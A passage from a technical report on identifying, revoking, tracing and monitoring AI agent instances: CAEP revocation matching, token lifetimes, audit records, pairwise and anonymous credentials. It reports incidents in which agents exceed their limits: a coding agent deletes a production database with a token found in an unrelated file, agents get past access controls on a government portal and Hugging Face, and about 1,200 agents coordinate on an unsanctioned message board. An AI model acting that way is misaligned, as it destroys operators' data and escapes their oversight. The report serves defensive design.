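The `sub_id` field identifies the subject of the event, and `txn` lets the supplier recognise other events from the same incident. Three more CAEP event types could be useful here. A `credential-change` event can report that the company has revoked a certificate and give its serial number. A `token-claims-change` event gives a new value for a claim, so the company could reduce A1's permission from placing orders to viewing them. A `risk-level-change` event reports a subject's risk level as low, medium or high, and the supplier might hold large orders if the level is high.

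### Why revoking a shared identity stops A2

A revocation event applies to every session that matches its subject, and a field that the company leaves out works as a wildcard. The framework's matching rule compares the event's subject *e* with another subject *s*. They match if, for every field *f*, at least one of these is true:

- *e* has no value for *f*
- *s* has no value for *f*
- *e* and *s* have the same value for *f*

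If the company names only the application, `purchasing-agent`, the event matches A1 and A2 equally. More specific subjects can separate them:

| What the event identifies | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| The application | Stops | Stops |
| The application and Alice | Stops | Stops if it is also working for Alice |
| A1's session | Stops | Continues, if the order service recorded separate sessions |
| Token `7f3c91` | Stops until it gets a new token | Continues, unless it has the same token |
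| Certificate `5c19e0…` | Stops until it gets a new certificate | Continues, unless it has the same certificate |

The condition about separate sessions comes from the second line of the rule. If the order service never recorded a session identifier for A2, that field is empty, so an event about A1's session also matches A2. Tulshibagwale and colleagues wrote the rule for deciding which events to send. A supplier's software may apply it more sensibly to revocation, but the company should test this before an incident. It should also agree with the supplier that revoking a single token has the intended effect, because CAEP's examples identify a token this way only when one of its claims changes.

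The framework has standard fields for a user, device, session, application, tenant, organisational unit and group, but none for an agent instance. The company can add one, but a supplier's software that doesn't recognise it may ignore it and apply the event to the whole application, which stops A2 as well. The company can prevent this by declaring the field critical, but a supplier that can't process the field must then discard the event, so A1 keeps ordering laptops.

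Ending a session also doesn't stop an agent from logging in again. If A1 and A2 authenticate with the same client secret, the authorization server can't refuse A1 without also refusing A2. Giving each instance its own login credentials solves this, whatever type of token the order service accepts.

Much also depends on the supplier. Under the framework, each deployment decides whether an event requires action or is only informational. Kasselman and colleagues forbid services from continuing to use cached tokens after a revocation notice, but make subscribing to those notices optional.

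The OpenID Foundation has finalized these standards and lists Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. Its *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance with policy, and a product doesn't have to support all three. A supplier could therefore comply with the profile and do nothing when the company reduces A1's permissions or raises its risk level.

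Microsoft calls its version continuous access evaluation. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August post on using it to revoke the tokens of service principals, the accounts that applications have in Entra. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, tokens are revoked when someone disables or deletes the service principal, or when Microsoft's software rates it as high risk. These triggers all apply to the account, so copies of an agent that share a service principal lose access together. The feature works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, and it doesn't cover managed identities, the accounts whose credentials Microsoft handles for the customer.

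### A 60-minute token and a 5-minute token

Suppose a vendor hosts A1, which places an unwanted order every 30 seconds starting at 02:13. At 02:25 the company revokes A1's access and blocks it from getting new tokens, but nobody can reach the process itself.

| | 60-minute token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Token in use at 02:25 | Valid from 01:40 to 02:40 | Valid from 02:22 to 02:27 |
| Orders before revocation | 24 | 24 |
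| Orders after revocation, with no notification | Up to 30 | Up to 4 |
| Orders after revocation, if a notification takes 10 seconds | Up to 1 | Up to 1 |
| Tokens A1 needs per day | 24 | 288 |

A token revoked at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is 30 minutes for a 60-minute token and 2.5 minutes for a 5-minute one. In this example, cutting the lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 prevents 26 orders. Cutting it to one minute could prevent at most 4 more and would require five times as many renewals. At that point, noticing the problem sooner would help more, because the first 24 orders went through before anyone reacted.

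The time it takes people to react to an incident varies widely. Goli describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent misbehaved, monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff contained the incident within an hour. In another case, an OpenAI agent got past access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency responsible did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. A token's lifetime makes no difference over a delay that long.

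Notifications also allow longer tokens. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, an access token lasts one hour by default, but up to 28 hours if the client supports revocation events. Microsoft argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security, which is true as long as the events arrive. If they didn't, A1 could place 3,360 orders with a new 28-hour token, but only 120 with a one-hour token. The Shared Signals Framework lets a receiver request a test event to check whether a stream that has sent no events is still working.

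### The PocketOS database deletion

Revocation can't help when an agent does all the harm in a single request. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses.

Crane, PocketOS's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It looked for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent one request with the token in a bearer header. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production data and the backups stored with it. Crane had created the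 token to add and remove web domains.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and agrees on the main facts. Railway's service authenticated the request and handled it as it would a command from a person or an automated build system.

Someone had been working with the agent and still had the session, so PocketOS could establish which command deleted the data, which token the agent used, and that the command came from the agent. The token alone would not have shown this. If a build server had used the same token and nobody had kept the session, PocketOS might well have blamed a faulty script.

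It is less clear why the agent did it. When Crane asked, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane published the reply and calls it a confession, but the model wrote it after the event. PocketOS can check the reply's claims about commands and rules against the session. Its claims about the agent's reasons are much weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation describes what led to the decision.

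Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported on the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), so the public record is mainly the accounts of two companies that each had a reason to blame the other.

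A key-bound token might have changed little, because the agent could also have used a private key stored on the same computer. If the agent had run under its own identity, in a sandbox without access to Crane's files, Railway's log would have recorded the agent's identity, and the agent would not have found the token. A session identifier in the log, as in Steele's demonstration, would have made the request easy to trace but would not have prevented it.

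Better attribution would not have saved the data either, but a narrower token or a delay could have. Railway recovered the database by 27 April. It now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its API, as it already did for deletions from its dashboard. A supplier could similarly hold unusually large orders until the morning, giving the company time to cancel.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server for agents because its tokens are short-lived and its tools are predefined, so that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That seems too confident. The trouble at PocketOS began when the agent looked for a token that nobody had given it, and restricting an agent's tools doesn't help if it can find a more powerful credential in a nearby file.

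Crane wants providers to make destructive actions require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Kasselman and colleagues describe how to do this with CIBA, a standard in which the authorization server sends an approval request to the user's phone. They do not accept a click in the agent's own window as authorization, because the agent's software controls that window. They concede that CIBA doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises during a task, which is when the PocketOS agent would have needed approval.

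### Finding everything the instance did

The company also needs a list of A1's other actions that night. For that list to be accurate, exclusivity has to hold for the whole period, not only at 02:13. If A2 used A1's token for ten minutes, the list will include the actions A2 took with it.

The weakest mechanism that suffices is again a separate bearer token for each instance, with a complete record of the tokens that A1 and its sub-agents received. The company can then ask each service to search its logs for those tokens. Five-minute tokens would produce up to 288 search terms for each day that A1 ran, so a stable instance identifier in every token is much more convenient.

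Such a search finds only what A1 did with its own credentials. At PocketOS, a search of Railway's records for the agent's identity would have missed the deletion, because the agent used Crane's token. To find actions like this, the company also needs to record A1's tool calls or outgoing network traffic from outside A1's process.

### Ruling out a stolen credential

If the company suspects theft, it has to find out whether the order came from its own deployment or from an outsider. A1, A2 and S can share a key for this purpose, as long as nobody outside the company could use it.

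If a token is bound to a key, investigators can rule out a thief who copied only the token, and if attestation shows that the key is held in hardware, they can also rule out one who copied the key.

A simpler method may be enough for an internal investigation. If all traffic to the supplier goes through one gateway, the company can check the gateway's log for the order. If the order is there, it came from inside the company. If it isn't, somebody probably used a stolen copy of the credential elsewhere. This works even with bearer tokens, but the supplier has no particular reason to trust the company's log. Neither method rules out an intruder who had taken over A1's machine and sent the order from there.

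### Explaining why the agent acted

To trace the order's origin, the investigator needs to know the session and the exact model version, which no credential contains. The minimum sufficient mechanism is a saved copy of everything the model received and produced, including outside web pages and tool results, with an identifier that links it to the order. This is enough even if the order was placed with a plain API key.

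Goli wants these records to include messages from other agents, because one agent's output may have led another to act. If S bought 400 laptops because A1 told it to, investigators would learn very little about the reason from S's session without A1's.

Good records also allow investigators to run experiments. If an investigator suspects that the reseller's web page contained planted text, they can rerun the session 100 times with the page and 100 times without it, using the same model and a fake order service. If the model orders 400 laptops in 90 of the runs with the page and in none of the runs without it, the page almost certainly contributed to the original order. Such a result is far better evidence than the agent's own explanation, but the experiment is possible only if the company saved the page and the provider still offers that version of the model.

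### Proving responsibility to an outsider

If the company refuses to pay, the supplier has to convince an arbitrator that the order came from the company. That requires identification only at the operator level, so the supplier doesn't need to know whether A1 or A2 placed the order. One signing key for the whole company would be enough.

But the supplier does need request binding, because the dispute may be about the quantity. This requires a timestamped signature over the order, made with a key that is known to be the company's and that nobody else could use.

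The company can't settle such a dispute in its favour with its own records. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an agent's record of itself can be useful but can't provide non-repudiation to a third party. To prove that it ordered 4 laptops, the company needs something the supplier signed.

A contract can reduce what either side has to prove. If the company agreed in advance to pay for every order placed with its credential, the supplier still has to show what the order said, but not who used the credential.

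### Watching a group of agents

Some misconduct is visible only when one looks at many agents together. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating some of its own agents when they got around controls on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the attack. Within hours it had reconstructed the timeline, including which credentials the intruder had touched, but it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

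OpenAI, the operator, identified the agents responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

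Goli cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

Such counts require a way to tell the agents apart. If all 1,200 agents had appeared under one name, 1,200 suspicious requests could have come from one agent or from all of them. The monitor also needs a record of which agent read which message, since this may explain how the misconduct spread. If the platform that runs the agents puts its own label on every message and tool call, and the agents can't change the labels, the monitor doesn't need cryptographic proof from each agent.

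The monitoring has to happen while the agents are running. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their architecture for reconstructing events afterwards, and they leave real-time enforcement out of scope.

### The six tasks compared

| Task | Identity level | Steps it needs | Weakest mechanism that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the right instance | Instance or sub-agent | Valid credential, exclusivity | A separate bearer token for each instance, and a record of who received it |
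| Find everything it did | Instance and its sub-agents | Valid credential, exclusivity for the whole period | The same, plus an outside record of tool calls or network traffic |
| Rule out a stolen credential | Deployment | Exclusivity against outsiders | A log of all outgoing requests for internal use; an attested hardware key to convince others |
| Explain why it acted | Session and model version | Origin | Saved inputs, outputs and tool results, with any credential |
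| Prove responsibility to an outsider | Operator | Valid credential, exclusivity against outsiders, request binding | A timestamped signature over the order, under a key known to be the company's |
| Watch a group for misconduct | Every instance, and the links between them | Exclusivity, origin | A label that the platform puts on every message and tool call |

Only the dispute with an outsider requires a signature over the order. The other tasks depend mostly on records that the company or its agent platform can keep itself.

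### The case for asking for less

None of these tasks requires every service to receive the same name for A1. Avoiding a shared name matters little for a company's purchasing agent, but much more for an agent that runs a person's private errands.

Flanagan worries about identifiers that services can link because an agent's requests can reveal what a person is trying to do, not only which websites they visit. If every service receives the same stable agent identifier, the services can combine their records and learn things that none could have learned alone. An agent instance that exists for 40 seconds leaves few records to combine, but a personal assistant may keep its identifier for years.

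Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information as possible in tokens, and prefer random strings with introspection where this matters. But introspection also reduces privacy, because the authorization server learns when and where the agent uses each token.

### Pairwise identifiers

A pairwise identifier is different for every service but stays the same at each one. OpenID Connect, the standard for logging in with OAuth, already defines such identifiers for users. For an agent, the company could compute

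identifier = HMAC(secret, A1 ‖ name of the service)

where HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key. The order service might always receive `p81c…` and a shipping company `f02a…`. Neither can work out that both mean A1.

Each service can still recognise A1 when it returns, limit how many orders it places, and apply a revocation to it. But investigators can't search several services for one name, so they need the company's help to find out what A1 is called at each. If the company loses the secret and kept no list of the identifiers, nobody can recompute them.

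This protects privacy only if nothing else identifies A1. The pairwise identifiers are pointless if A1 uses the same public key everywhere or a certificate with its SPIFFE name, or if every token contains Alice's email address. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, which uses a different key for each service, would work well with pairwise identifiers.

### Encrypted chain identifiers

The chain identifier that helps investigators connect the steps of a delegation also lets every service along the way connect them. The authorization server can encrypt the identifier before putting it in each token:

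*c* = Encrypt(public key, chain identifier, *r*)

where *r* is a new random number each time. Two tokens from the same chain then contain different values of *c*, and only the holder of the matching private key can tell that they belong together. That could be the company or an independent auditor.

The encrypted identifier is less useful to the order service than a pairwise identifier, because the service can't tell that ten rejected orders came from one agent and so can't use the identifier to block that agent. Investigators depend on whoever holds the private key, who might refuse to help or might lie. The authorization server can make lying harder by saving *r*. If it later reveals the chain identifier and *r*, anyone can repeat the encryption and check that the result is *c*.

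### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential proves that an issuer authorised its holder, without revealing who the holder is. One way to make one is with a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a value it can't read. In the RSA version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All the arithmetic is modulo *N*.

1. A1 chooses a random token number *n* and a random *r*, and sends the issuer *b* = Hash(*n*)·*r*^*e*.
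2. The issuer checks that A1 is entitled to a token and returns *b*^*d*, which equals Hash(*n*)^*d*·*r*.
3. A1 divides by *r* and gets the signature *s* = Hash(*n*)^*d*.
4. A1 sends *n* and *s* to a service, which checks that *s*^*e* = Hash(*n*) and that nobody has used *n* before.

The issuer knows that A1 got a token, but the random *r* hides which one, so the issuer can't recognise *n* and *s* later, even if it works with the service. Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, includes a version of this method. The issuer can still limit abuse by giving each agent only, say, ten tokens a night.

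Of these options, anonymous tokens make an investigator's work hardest. If the 02:13 order came with an anonymous token, the supplier could show that one of the issuer's approved agents placed it, but neither the supplier nor the issuer could tell from the token which one. The issuer also can't revoke A1's unused tokens without replacing its own key, which cancels everyone else's unused tokens too.

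The basic version is also a bearer credential, since anyone who copies an unused *n* and *s* can spend them. A1 can fix this by using a new public key as *n* and signing the order with the matching private key. The supplier then has proof of possession and request binding without knowing which agent it is dealing with.

| What the agent presents | What the order service can recognise | What it takes to trace the order to A1 |
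|---|---|---|
| The same identifier everywhere | A1, here and at other services | The company's record of instances |
| A pairwise identifier | A1, but only here | The company's record and its secret or list |
| An encrypted chain identifier | Nothing about A1 | The company's record and the private key |
| An anonymous credential | Only that the issuer approved the agent | Evidence from outside the credential |

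A service can choose a different one of these for each kind of request. The supplier could accept an anonymous token from any agent reading its price list, since hardly anyone will need to trace that request. It could then ask for a pairwise identifier and a signature when the agent places an order.
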